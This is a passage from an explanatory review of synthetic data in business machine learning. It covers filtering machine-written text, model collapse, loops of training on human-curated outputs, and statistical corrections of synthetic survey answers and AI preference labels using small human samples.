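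Drayson and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia text with two very small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They repeatedly fine-tuned each model on a mixture of human text and its own output, which can lead to model collapse. They then measured perplexity on human text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. It is 20 if the model gives each token in the text a 5% chance, and 2 if it gives each a 50% chance. After the last round, perplexity was 1.5% to 7.4% lower with the filter than with unfiltered data in 11 of 12 comparisons, and 26% lower in the other.

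When the pool was half human and half synthetic text, the filter did better than a perfect detector that removed all the synthetic text. Drayson and colleagues conclude that some synthetic text is useful when mixed with enough human text. The amount of training may also have contributed, because their method draws one and a half times as many texts as the pool contains, including repeats, while a perfect detector would leave only half the pool.

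*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring whole batches of text before training, using their vocabulary, their rare phrases and how much several models disagree about how predictable the text is. So far, the evidence doesn't show that this helps. In the main test, most of the synthetic text consisted of a few repetitive templates, and a simple vocabulary measure ranked batches by contamination better than the combined score did. In the training test, a small model learned eight invented facts about equally well with and without the filter, so there was no loss to recover.

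That test did show that filtering too much can delete facts. Synthetic text made up 70% of the data, and when Myakala and colleagues removed the most suspicious 75%, they lost two or three of the eight facts. Similarly, a shop that overestimates how many of its reviews are machine-written could delete the few that mention the hinge.

### When machine text is harder to recognize

Drayson and colleagues' detector was right about 95% of the time on familiar kinds of text, but 86% of the time on new subjects and text by GPT-4, which it had not seen in training. Detection is also unreliable on product reviews. As a detector gets worse, its weights for human and machine text become more alike. Suppose half of a shop's reviews are human. If human reviews get an average weight of 0.9 and machine-written ones 0.1, 90% of the sample is human. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the share falls to 60%, and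 with equal weights it is 50%, the same as before filtering.

Zhang and colleagues' preference for human-like text helped with GPT-3.5's translations but failed with GPT-4's. They suspect this is because GPT-4's were the hardest to detect, but their detector was right 67.9% of the time for GPT-4 and 68.0% for GPT-3.5, a difference too small to explain the contrast. GPT-4's most human-looking translations may have been no better for training than its others.

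Even an accurate detector is a poor filter for customer data, because it selects reviews by who worded them rather than by what they say about the product. It will tend to drop a buyer's complaint about a hinge if a model polished the wording, and keep a human-written "it's ok". A company that collects its own reviews could ask customers whether they used a model and keep their original drafts.

Synthetic text is predictable, which makes it less useful for training but easier for detectors to recognize. If developers teach models to write with the range of real people, as HumanLM attempts, synthetic text will be harder to filter out. Reduced variety should then do less harm too, but more realistic wording would not supply missing facts about customers.

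## Repeated training on model output that people have selected

A company that regularly retrains its model may train it on text from earlier versions. If nobody selects from that text or adds to it, the output can become less varied and less accurate with every round. If people choose which outputs to keep, the model gets better at pleasing them on average, but a style that only a minority prefers can disappear. Adding human-written data in every round limits both effects. These conclusions come from mathematical proofs and small simulations rather than from data on deployed business systems.

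### Model collapse and the reply to it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning about model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They describe an early stage, in which a model loses rare kinds of output, and a late stage, in which its output hardly varies and barely resembles the original data.

Chance alone can cause the early stage. Suppose one lunchbox review in 1,000 mentions a sharp edge, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 1,000 reviews to train the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the edge. If that happens, the next model learns nothing about it, and neither does any later one. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each model learns only from its predecessor's output and copies the frequencies in it perfectly, the models eventually produce only one kind of output.

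They also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. After training on the real articles, it had a perplexity of 34 (lower is better). Over successive generations trained only on model output, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly. That version also used ten training passes instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

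Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers usually add new data to what they have instead of replacing it. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. The error grew from round to round when each model's stories replaced the earlier data, but it stayed the same or fell when they added the new stories to that data. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the growing set contained only model-written stories, so the benefit did not come only from having more data.

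They proved a similar result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If synthetic data replaces the old data, the error after $n$ rounds is $n$ times that of the first model. If the data accumulates, the multiple is

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < 1.65$$

After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the original in the first case and 1.55 times in the second, where each new batch adds less error because it makes up a smaller part of the total.

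A model can lose details even when its average error stays within a limit. In a test with images of faces, error still rose slowly when the data accumulated. The images kept major differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. A model trained on accumulated reviews might likewise keep common complaints and lose rare ones. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that a model trained on accumulated data can be worse than one trained only on real data.

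*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to add new real data in every round. This also helps businesses because new reviews can describe faults that appeared after the older reviews were written.

### How people's picks change the next model

People often choose which model outputs to keep. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user can ask for a larger version of a favorite. The public data set JourneyDB collects the pictures that users enlarged. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyzed what happens if a developer trains each new model on the outputs that users picked from the previous one.

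In each round of their loop, the model produces $K$ candidates, and a person picks one. The chance of picking a candidate rises with its reward $r$, a number for how much people like it, according to the Bradley-Terry model extended to more than two options. The next model then learns to produce outputs in the same proportions as the picks. When there are many candidates, an output's new share is proportional to its old share times $e$ to the power of its reward:

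$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_t(x)\, e^{r(x)}}{\sum_y p_t(y)\, e^{r(y)}}$$

The denominator makes the shares add up to one.

Suppose a lunchbox shop's chatbot writes half its replies in a cheerful style and half in a plain one. The cheerful style has a reward advantage of 0.2, so it would win 55% of direct comparisons. Each round of training multiplies the ratio of cheerful to plain replies by $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22. After 10 rounds the ratio is 7.4 to 1, so 88% of replies are cheerful. After 20 rounds, 98% are.

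The change is slower when customers see fewer candidates, because the candidates are more likely to all have the same style, in which case the pick makes no difference. With two candidates, the cheerful share is about 73% after 10 rounds and 88% after 20.

Ferbach and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much the average of $e^{r}$ rises in each round:

$$\text{increase} \ge \frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\text{variance of } e^{r}}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

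where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward any output can get. The guaranteed improvement is largest when the outputs differ most in how much people like them. As the loop removes less popular outputs, those differences shrink and so does the guaranteed improvement. In the end only outputs with the highest reward remain.

The proof assumes that one fixed reward describes everyone's picks, that training reproduces the picked outputs perfectly, and that there is no sampling error. Under these assumptions, $t$ rounds of selecting from many candidates have the same effect as RLHF with penalty strength $\tau = 1/t$. Each additional round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty for departing from the original model, and a company can end up optimizing its chatbot for approval without training a reward model.

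Under the formula, an output with a share of zero stays at zero whatever its reward would be, so picking alone could never introduce the missing offer of a spare hinge.

### Fresh human data in every round

Now suppose that 30% of the training data in every round is new human-written text, half cheerful and half plain. If $p$ is the current share of cheerful replies, the next share is

$$p_{\text{new}} = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times \frac{p\,e^{0.2}}{p\,e^{0.2} + (1-p)}$$

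The share stops changing at about 61%. The same calculation for other amounts of human text gives these results:

| Human-written share of each round's data | Eventual share of cheerful replies |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 88% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 30% | 61% |
| 50% | 55% |

Even a little human text keeps the plain style from disappearing, but keeping the two styles nearly equal takes a lot of it. The human text also has to contain the minority's style. If the shop's staff write all of it and prefer a cheerful style, it won't preserve the plain replies.

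Ferbach and colleagues proved that mixing in real data keeps the model within a fixed distance of that data while the average reward still ends up above its starting level. Their proof of the distance limit requires real data to make up more than half of each round's data when people choose between two candidates, or more than three-quarters when they choose among four. A loop can also settle with less real data, as the one in the example does.

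They also ran simulations with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats, using a program instead of people to select images. When the program favored images it recognized as airplanes, the model produced almost only airplanes after ten rounds. In another test, the program favored images it could classify with confidence, whatever their class. The average reward rose as expected, but some classes became much more common than others. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

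The second test points to a risk for companies that let a reward model choose which outputs to train on. Even a seemingly neutral preference for clear, confident replies could gradually remove answers about unusual problems, because those are harder to write clearly.

### Picks that are noisy or dishonest

Customers have different preferences, and each person's choices can be inconsistent. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) represented both by adding random variation to the rewards. They proved that the loop still converges, but that without human reference data the result is unstable, so a tiny change in rewards can produce a completely different outcome.

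If the two reply styles have the same reward, they stay at 50% each. If one style's reward is 0.01 higher, that style eventually takes over completely, though it needs about 400 rounds to reach 98%. When 30% of the text in every round is human-written and evenly split between the styles, the same advantage raises that style's share to only about 51%. A company can rarely measure rewards to within 0.01, so without human text it can't predict which style will take over.

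With many candidates, disagreement among the people picking can also make an output more common in this model. Suppose half of all picks are made with a reward of +1 for a joke and half with −1, while a plain reply always gets 0. Both have an average reward of 0, but the average of $e^r$ is 1.54 for the joke and 1 for the plain reply. Jokes become more common because the people who like them raise their share more than the people who dislike them lower it.

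Some picks may be dishonest, for instance if a competitor pays people to choose badly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) proved that the average reward for genuine users still rises if the dishonest picks tend to favor outputs that genuine users like too. If they tend to favor outputs that genuine users dislike, that guarantee fails, and adding real data is not enough to restore it. A company therefore needs to check where its picks come from. Raters who copy a chatbot are a milder case. Their picks probably agree with average human taste often enough for the reward to keep rising, but they would also pull the model toward the chatbot's habits.

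### Approval can rise while a minority loses out

Zhao and colleagues apply random variation to each candidate separately, so it doesn't represent a customer who consistently prefers plain replies. Suppose 55% of the shop's customers always choose a cheerful reply if they see one, and the other 45% always choose a plain one. With two candidates, cheerful replies again win 55% of the comparisons between styles, and their share rises to about 88% after 20 rounds.

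If customers approve only of replies in the style they prefer, overall approval rises from 50% to about 54%, but approval among customers who prefer plain replies falls from 50% to about 12%. A manager who sees only the overall figure would think the chatbot had improved for everyone. The training data would also seem to confirm this, since a growing share of the selected replies would be cheerful.

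But collapse is not inevitable when tastes are this distinct. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which each pick follows one of two preferences, chosen at random. If the first preference decides 55% of the picks and the two favor clearly different outputs, the model's output settles close to a 55–45 split. The proof assumes many candidates and perfect training. It also assumes that outputs neither preference particularly favors become less common in every round, and that picks made under one preference do little to promote the other's favorites.

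The number of candidates matters here because customers can only pick a style they are shown. Suppose plain replies have become rare, with a share $s$. The chance that a set of $K$ independent candidates includes one is about $Ks$. If a minority $m$ of customers always picks it, the new share is about

$$s_{\text{new}} \approx m K s$$

The style recovers if $mK$ is more than 1 and disappears if it is less. For customers who make up 45% of the total, $mK$ is 0.9 with two candidates and 1.8 with four. With four, the cheerful share settles at about 59% instead of rising to 100%. A minority of 10% would need more than ten candidates. Few customers would read that many replies, but a company could get a similar effect by including different styles in every set, as Community Alignment did.

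This calculation assumes absolute preferences. If all customers merely lean toward cheerful replies, showing more candidates speeds up the loss of plain ones. Preference labels alone don't distinguish the two cases, but a company can do so by having the same customers choose repeatedly. If each customer's choices are consistent, there are probably distinct groups to serve.

Falahati and colleagues also ran simulations with the CIFAR-10 pictures, in which each preference favored one class. They measured variety by entropy, which can be converted into an equivalent number of equally common classes. Ten would mean that all classes were equally common:

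| Preferences guiding the picks | Equivalent number of equally common classes |
|---|---|
| One | 1.0 |
| Two, split 70–30 | 1.0 |
| Two, split 60–40 | 2.2 |
| Two, split 50–50 | 3.0 |
| Three, equal | 3.9 |
| Five, equal | 5.4 |

Variety improved with more preferences, but a preference that governed 30% of the picks barely protected the class it favored. The theory predicts that this class would keep about 30% of the output if tastes were fully separate. The simulation lost minority output more easily than the theory predicts, perhaps because real training is imperfect. The researchers also trained the small language model GPT-2 with two preferred text lengths, and the model kept more variety in length when the two were further apart. When tastes are close together, the model may settle on a compromise.

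### The model's owner and the public

A company usually filters its model's output before customers see any of it. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop with two stages of selection. The model's owner picks outputs for training, the public picks from what the new model produces, and the public's picks enter the data for the next round. The proofs assume that preferences stay fixed, that training is perfect, and that synthetic data eventually swamps the original data.

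If the owner and the public like the same outputs best, the loop converges on those outputs, and their agreement speeds up the loss of variety. If their favorites partly overlap, only the shared ones remain. Suppose a shop owner's two equal favorites are apologies and repair guides, while customers' are refunds and repair guides. The chatbot would eventually offer only repair guides.

If they share no favorites, the paper concludes that the owner determines what survives and the public can only choose within those limits. This seems to depend on more than who picks first. With many candidates, the owner's picks multiply an output's share by $e^{r_O}$ and the public's picks multiply it by $e^{r_P}$, apart from the scaling that makes the shares add up to one. If both sets of picks fully shape the next round, the combined effect is

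$$e^{r_O} \times e^{r_P} = e^{r_O + r_P}$$

and the output with the highest total wins. If the shop prefers promotional replies by 0.2 and customers prefer plain ones by 0.3, plain replies gain ground in every round, even though the shop picks first. The owner does have the final say if it removes an option completely. It also has more power if its picks make up more of the training data.

*The Alignment Game* also presents an impossibility theorem. When the two sides have different favorites, no loop of this kind can simultaneously preserve what each side alone likes best, give both sides equal influence, and reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting model.

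This is consistent with the finding that two preferences can preserve variety, because the loops combine preferences differently. In the two-stage loop, an output has to do well with both the owner and the public, while in the other loop it only has to do well with one group at a time. A company that wants to serve different customers should therefore keep some picks from each group, instead of only the replies that every group approves.

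### When models learn from each other

The loops described so far involve one model, but companies also train models on other models' output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that each learn from a mixture of real data, their own output and the other's output. They proved that the pair settles into a stable state if both use enough real data. The proof assumes mathematical conditions that large neural networks generally don't meet, such as that the training problem has a single best solution.

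When two models train on each other's output, more human selection can make one of them worse. Suppose a shop's chatbot and its review summarizer learn from each other's text. Customers pick chatbot replies that are one point friendlier and one point shorter than before, and the chatbot learns from those picks. The summarizer copies the shorter style, and training on its curt summaries then makes the chatbot less friendly, by 1.5 points for each point of length lost. The chatbot ends up half a point less friendly than it started, even though customers picked friendlier replies.

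Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example of a reversal with a text model and an image model. With their numbers, however, repeated training would make the two models' outputs swing further and further, so the loop would never settle into the state the example describes.

Their simulations give better support. They trained two image models, one to prefer warm colors and one to prefer cool colors, and then added more simulated human picks, made by a color-based formula, for the warm model. The extra picks brought the warm model closer to its preference when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but moved it further away in a setting where it relied more on the cool model's images.

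In a test of two small language models, one summarized long articles and the other paraphrased short texts, and each learned only from the other's data. Both got better at handling the other's kind of text but hardly improved on their own kind. A company could collect thousands of selections this way without improving the task its customers care about.

### When exposure changes what people like

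All these results assume that people's preferences stay the same. A customer who has read cheerful replies for months may start to find plain ones cold. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added this possibility to the loop. They describe both outputs and preferences as lists of features, such as tone and topic. After each round, preferences move a little toward the average features of the model's output:

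$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}_{t+1}$$

Here $w$ is the preference, $\bar{\varphi}$ is the average output and $\beta$ sets how quickly people adapt.

If all the training data consists of model outputs that people selected, any output can provably take over permanently, provided its features are distinct, it starts with a large enough share, and people's preferences start close to it. People would then prefer that output partly because the model had kept showing it to them, so high approval would no longer show that the company had found what its customers originally wanted. But with enough human reference data, the loop ends in the same state wherever it starts.

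Guaranteeing this requires an extremely high proportion of reference data. If people would choose the most appealing possible output over the least appealing one 88% of the time, the paper's formula requires more than 99.7% of the data to be reference data. The true requirement is probably much lower, because the proof allows for the worst case at every step.

In simulations with the CIFAR-10 pictures, people's choices were far more predictable than that, and 90% real data was enough to keep the classes nearly equal for 20 rounds. Without real data, a simulated population that initially preferred airplanes led the model to produce more than 95% airplanes, and one that preferred cats led it to cats. But preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round, and at most about 18% over the whole run. Since the model would also have drifted toward airplanes if preferences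 had stayed fixed, these runs don't show how much the change in preferences added.

Wei and colleagues also looked for a cheaper mix of reference data that would keep each of four classes, whose real images were expensive to collect, at 8% of the output or more. Reference images spread evenly over all ten classes missed this target when they made up half of the data and met it when they made up 80%, at a cost of 65,600 units. A mix that concentrated on the classes at risk met the target with 33% reference data, at a cost of about 44,000 units. A shop could similarly spend its budget on replies written for customers whose preferences are disappearing from the picks, but it would first have to identify those customers.

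### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these papers shows that the dynamics it describes occur in a deployed business system. JourneyDB shows that images picked by users end up in public data sets, but not that a company trained several generations of a model on such images or that the output narrowed as a result. In the simulations, programs or formulas did the picking, and most of the models were tiny by current standards.

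Commercial training also differs from the simplest loops in ways that would slow a loop down. Companies keep old data, add new human data and change their training methods between versions. The outputs people pick may be only a small part of a model's training data. If a company retrains every three months, 20 rounds take five years, and its customers and products will have changed by then. But a company that updates a chatbot every week on customers' picks could complete 20 rounds in five months.

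A company can check its own system for these effects by giving every version the same customer questions and counting how often each style or solution appears in the replies. It should also ask different groups of customers separately whether they are satisfied. It should record every candidate reply customers saw as well as the one they picked, because if 90% of the candidates were cheerful, picking cheerful replies 90% of the time doesn't show that customers prefer them.

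## Correcting synthetic answers with a small human sample

A company that surveys synthetic respondents can put the same question to a small random sample of real customers, measure how far the synthetic answers are off on average, and subtract that error. This gives a sound estimate of the overall average even when the model is poor. But the company will still need nearly as many human answers as it would without the model unless the synthetic answers reflect how individual customers differ, and the correction can fail badly if the customers who reply feel differently from those who don't.

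### Subtracting the average error

Suppose the lunchbox shop has a list of 10,000 customers and wants to know how likely they are to buy a new lunchbox, on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model answers for every customer, and the synthetic answers average 3.9. The shop then asks 200 customers chosen at random. Their own answers average 3.4, while the synthetic answers for the same 200 people average 3.8. The synthetic answers are therefore about 0.4 too high, and the corrected estimate is 3.9 − 0.4, or 3.5.

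In general, with $N$ synthetic answers $\hat{y}_i$ and $n$ people who also gave an answer $y_j$ of their own, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \hat{y}_j)$$

Machine-learning researchers have called this prediction-powered inference since 2023. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. It works because the average gap in a random sample differs only by chance from the average gap on the whole list. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method needs human answers from a representative part of the population but assumes nothing about the quality of the predictions.

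The shop could also have ignored the model and used the human average of 3.4. The corrected figure is 0.1 higher because the synthetic answers averaged 3.8 for the 200 people and 3.9 for the full list, which suggests that the 200 were slightly less keen. Whether that adjustment improves the estimate depends on how well the model distinguishes keen customers from reluctant ones.

### What the synthetic answers are worth

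Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight $\lambda$ that controls how far the estimate relies on the model:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \text{human mean} + \lambda\,(\text{synthetic mean for everyone} - \text{synthetic mean for the sample})$$

In the example, the estimate is $3.4 + 0.1\lambda$. A weight of $\lambda = 1$ gives the original correction, and a weight of $\lambda = 0$ gives the human average alone.

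With unlimited synthetic answers, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the human and synthetic answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them across people. The best weight is $\rho\,\sigma_y/\sigma_f$, which reduces the variance to

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

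The synthetic answers therefore reduce the number of people the company has to ask by the square of the correlation. The last column of the table shows what happens with a weight of 1, if human and synthetic answers vary equally:

| Correlation across people | Human answers saved with the best weight | Effect with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 60% more needed |
| 0.5 | 25% | No change |
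| 0.7 | 49% | 40% saved |
| 0.9 | 81% | 80% saved |

Digital twins in the Columbia study reached a correlation of about 0.20, so they would save a company 4 interviews in 100. Without a weight on the twins' answers, including them could make the estimate less precise than using the human answers alone.

The model in the earlier example ranks lunchboxes well but predicts that every parent will give a particular lunchbox the same rating. A model like this doesn't improve the corrected estimate, because the two synthetic averages are equal and cancel out, leaving only the human average.

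The company also has to estimate the best weight from its small human sample, and it can get the weight wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe their method as always improving on human answers alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only for large samples. For normally distributed answers, the correlation has to exceed

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

before the weighted correction helps. A correlation of 0.2 therefore requires more than 27 human answers, and a correlation of 0.1 more than 102. Using the same people to choose the weight and to estimate the average can also make the margin of error look too small. Splitting the sample in half avoids this, but then a correlation of 0.2 requires more than 54 answers.

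### A test on real surveys

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests the correction on three questions from US surveys, about what people had eaten in the past day, their standard of living compared with their parents', and the Supreme Court. The researchers had four small language models answer for the participants, either prompting the models with demographics or a written persona, or fine-tuning them on survey data. They then used 100 human answers to correct the results.

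| | Average error | Change in effective number of human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers alone | 35% to 86% | – |
| Corrected, weight of 1 | 7% to 19% | 32% to 43% fewer |
| Corrected, estimated weight | 3% to 5% | 1% to 7% more |

The ranges cover the four ways of producing synthetic answers. One fine-tuned model overestimated people's daily calories by 181%, but the weighted correction cut the error to 3%.

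The corrected estimate gets most of its accuracy from the human answers. The average weights were only 0.05 to 0.3, and a gain of 7% means that 100 people plus all the synthetic answers were as informative as 107 people. The best result, for the food question, was equivalent to 114 people. The gains also shrank as the researchers increased the human sample from 50 to 200. A company that compared the corrected estimate only with the uncorrected one would conclude that the synthetic panel had become accurate, when 100 interviews alone would have been almost as accurate.

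Human answers can also improve the model. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a fine-tuning method that reduced the real data needed by 53–69%, and describes fine-tuning and correction as complementary. But a company can't use the same answers for both, because a model fits the answers it was trained on unusually well, so the measured gap between its answers and human ones would be too small. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between the two uses, the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

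### An accurate average with worse subgroups

Correcting the overall average can make the estimates for some groups less accurate. Krsteski and colleagues shifted all of a fine-tuned model's answers about food so that their average matched the corrected one. The error fell for six of the seven groups they checked, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

When the model's errors differ between groups, a single overall correction can fix the average but make one group's answers less accurate. Suppose the synthetic answers are 0.6 points too high for fathers and 0.1 too high for mothers, and the shop has equal numbers of each. The overall correction lowers every answer by 0.35. The average is now right, but fathers' answers are still 0.25 too high, and the error in mothers' answers has grown from 0.1 too high to 0.25 too low.

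The estimated difference between fathers and mothers is still wrong by 0.5, because the same shift applies to both groups and cancels out when the shop subtracts one from the other. Mozer proves this for experiments that compare a treated group with an untreated one, and shows that more human answers don't reduce the error as long as both groups receive the same correction. The shop would have to correct each group separately, using enough human answers from each.

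Errors can run in opposite directions for different groups. Tigre and Souto examined answers by the open model Falcon-40B to the US election survey that Bisbee and colleagues used. The model put Democrats' rating of their own party 18.7 points too low on a 100-point scale, and Republicans' rating of the same party 3 points too high. Shifting both ratings upward by the same amount to correct the Democrats' figure would have made the Republicans' figure less accurate.

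### The wrong people and the wrong answers

Prediction-powered inference also assumes that the synthetic panel and the human sample represent the same population. Tigre and Souto's distinction between the wrong mix of customers and the wrong answers covers the case in which they don't. They write a panel's error as the sum of the two:

$$\underbrace{\sum_x [p_T(x) - p_S(x)]\,\mu_T(x)}_{\text{wrong people}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p_S(x)\,[\mu_T(x) - \mu_S(x)]}_{\text{wrong answers}}$$

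Here $p_T(x)$ is the share of real customers who are type $x$, and $p_S(x)$ is the share of the synthetic panel that is type $x$. For that type, the average real answer is $\mu_T(x)$ and the average synthetic answer is $\mu_S(x)$.

Suppose 40% of the shop's customers live in cities and 60% in the country, and their real averages are 4.0 and 3.0. The overall average is 3.4. A supplier sells the shop a panel that is 70% urban, and the model overstates every answer by 0.2. The wrong mix of people adds 0.3 to the panel's average and the wrong answers add 0.2:

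| What the shop does | Estimate (true value 3.4) |
|---|---|
| Uses the panel as it is | 3.9 |
| Reweights the panel to 40% urban | 3.6 |
| Subtracts the average gap, but keeps the wrong mix | 3.7 |
| Does both | 3.4 |

Reweighting leaves the 0.2 in place, while subtracting the gap corrects the answers but not the mix.

Reweighting also makes the sample less informative. In this example, each rural profile counts three and a half times as much as an urban one, so 10,000 profiles are only as informative as about 7,000. If the panel contained hardly any rural customers, the result would depend on a handful of profiles.

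### Trust, correct or walk away

Tigre and Souto turn this distinction into a series of checks, starting with the cheapest. The company compares the profiles in the panel with its customer records, and gives up on the panel if reweighting would leave less than 1% of its effective size. It then has several language models answer the same survey, and should also give up if they disagree about which segments are keenest. Agreement is less conclusive, since models can rank the segments in the same order and still give very different scores, as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Falcon-40B did in the election data.

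The remaining check needs human answers. Within each segment, the company calculates a slope, which is how much human answers rise when the synthetic answer rises by one point. A slope of 1 is ideal, and Tigre and Souto accept anything from 0.5 to 1.5.

| Verdict | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Trust the synthetic answers | A panel that covers the target customers, and human answers showing acceptable slopes in every segment that matters |
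| Correct them | The same evidence, plus a complete list of everyone invited to the human survey, with their characteristics, a synthetic answer for each, and a record of who replied |
| Walk away | One failed check |

In one example, a company tests a biodegradable cleaning product on 200 real customers. The slope is 1.12 for young urban women, so the company can trust the synthetic answers for that group. It is 0.73 for suburban men aged 35 to 44, whose synthetic answers need correcting, and 0.48 for rural women over 55, for whom the company should rely on its human survey alone. The company can make the correction if it drew the 200 people from its own customer list, but not if it bought a ready-made panel with no record of who declined, even though the slopes are the same in both cases.

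A good slope alone doesn't justify the verdict "trust." If every synthetic answer is exactly half a point too high, the slope is still 1, so the company should also compare the averages. Tigre and Souto describe their limits as working defaults and apply them inconsistently. A slope of 0.48 leads to "walk away" in the example, but slopes of 0.21 to 0.28 lead to "correct" in their analysis of grocery purchases. Even a well-founded verdict applies only to the kind of question, customer group, model version and prompt that were tested, so the company should check again after a model update.

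### When unhappy customers don't reply

The company needs the list of everyone invited because the people who reply are rarely a random sample. Tigre and Souto's correction allows for this by giving more weight to the kinds of customer who seldom reply. If everyone on the list counts equally, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\hat{\mu}_i + \frac{R_i}{\hat{\pi}_i}\,(y_i - \hat{\mu}_i)\right]$$

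Here $M$ is the number of people invited, and $\hat{\mu}_i$ is a prediction of person $i$'s answer from their characteristics and the synthetic answer. $R_i$ is 1 if the person replied and 0 if not, and $\hat{\pi}_i$ is their estimated chance of replying. As before, the estimate is an average prediction plus an average gap. But if only a quarter of rural customers reply, the gap for each one who does counts four times.

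In simulations, this estimate was close to the truth if either the predicted answers or the estimated chances of replying were right. But when only the predicted answers were right, intervals that should have contained the true average 95% of the time did so 88–94% of the time.

The method failed when whether people replied depended on the answer they would have given. The intervals then contained the true value in at most 0.2% of simulations, even when the rest of the analysis was set up correctly.

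Suppose half of the shop's customers would rate the new lunchbox 4 and half would rate it 2, for an average of 3. If 40% of the first group reply but only 20% of the second group do, the replies average 3.33. If nothing in the shop's records distinguishes the two groups, the shop cannot tell that the second is underrepresented. Inviting more people only narrows the margin of error around 3.33, which is why the intervals almost never contained the true average.

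Tigre and Souto found the same pattern when they hid some of the human answers in two real data sets. When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded characteristics, the corrected average rating of each political party was within 0.03 points of the true average on the 100-point scale. When the chance depended on the answer itself, the error was 5 to 6 points. They withheld 99 of 12,000 estimates because some people had almost no estimated chance of replying. They chose which answers to hide, so the experiment doesn't show how often real customers stay silent because of what they think.

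An earlier version of Tigre and Souto's correction had seemed to work very well, but they found that the term meant to correct the model's answers canceled out of the formula. The accurate results had come from the average of the real sample. As in the study by Krsteski and colleagues, human answers can make a method look good even when the synthetic ones contribute little or nothing.

### Correcting preference labels

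The same idea works for AI feedback. Liu and colleagues describe an AI judge's choices as a stand-in for the probability that a person would prefer one answer over another, so a developer can measure the judge's error and subtract it.

Suppose a shop's customers prefer short chatbot replies 60% of the time, but its AI judge picks the short one in only 45% of 10,000 pairs. The shop has people label another 400 pairs, and they choose the short reply in 59% of them, while the AI judge chooses it in 44% of the same pairs. Adding this 15-point gap to the judge's original 45% gives 60%. If the shop instead mixed the 400 human labels with the 10,000 AI labels, short replies would win only 45.5% of the combined set.

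*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* builds this correction into training. Its main method extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO minimizes a loss, a number that is high when the model favors answers the labels reject. The corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{AI pairs}}(\text{AI labels}) - \left[L_{\text{human pairs}}(\text{AI labels}) - L_{\text{human pairs}}(\text{human labels})\right]$$

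The part in brackets estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. If the human-labeled pairs come from a different source, the method gives more weight to those that resemble the AI-labeled ones.

The researchers tested this with AI judges that they had deliberately biased, for instance toward long summaries. In the main test, 20% of the labels came from the source they wanted to match. The figures for summaries show how often a judge preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary:

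| Training labels | Judge that supplied the target labels | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| AI and target labels mixed | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| AI labels corrected with target labels | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| Target labels only | 81.6% | 77.2% |

The correction closed between a quarter and two-fifths of the gap between mixed labels and a full set of target labels. Correcting with 10% target labels scored higher than mixing in 30% according to the first judge (73.4% versus 72.5%), and about the same according to the independent judge.

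Software supplied all the labels in these experiments, with a Claude model standing in for human raters in the summary and dialogue tests and another program doing so in a test on movie reviews. The results show that the method can pull training toward a chosen set of preferences, but not how well it handles real raters, who disagree with one another. The researchers also measured uncertainty for only a single training run, so differences of two or three points might change if the training were repeated.

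*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators. It reports results competitive with training on fully human-labeled data, using far fewer human labels. It also reports that the gains over uncorrected synthetic labels were largest where those labels differed most from human preferences.

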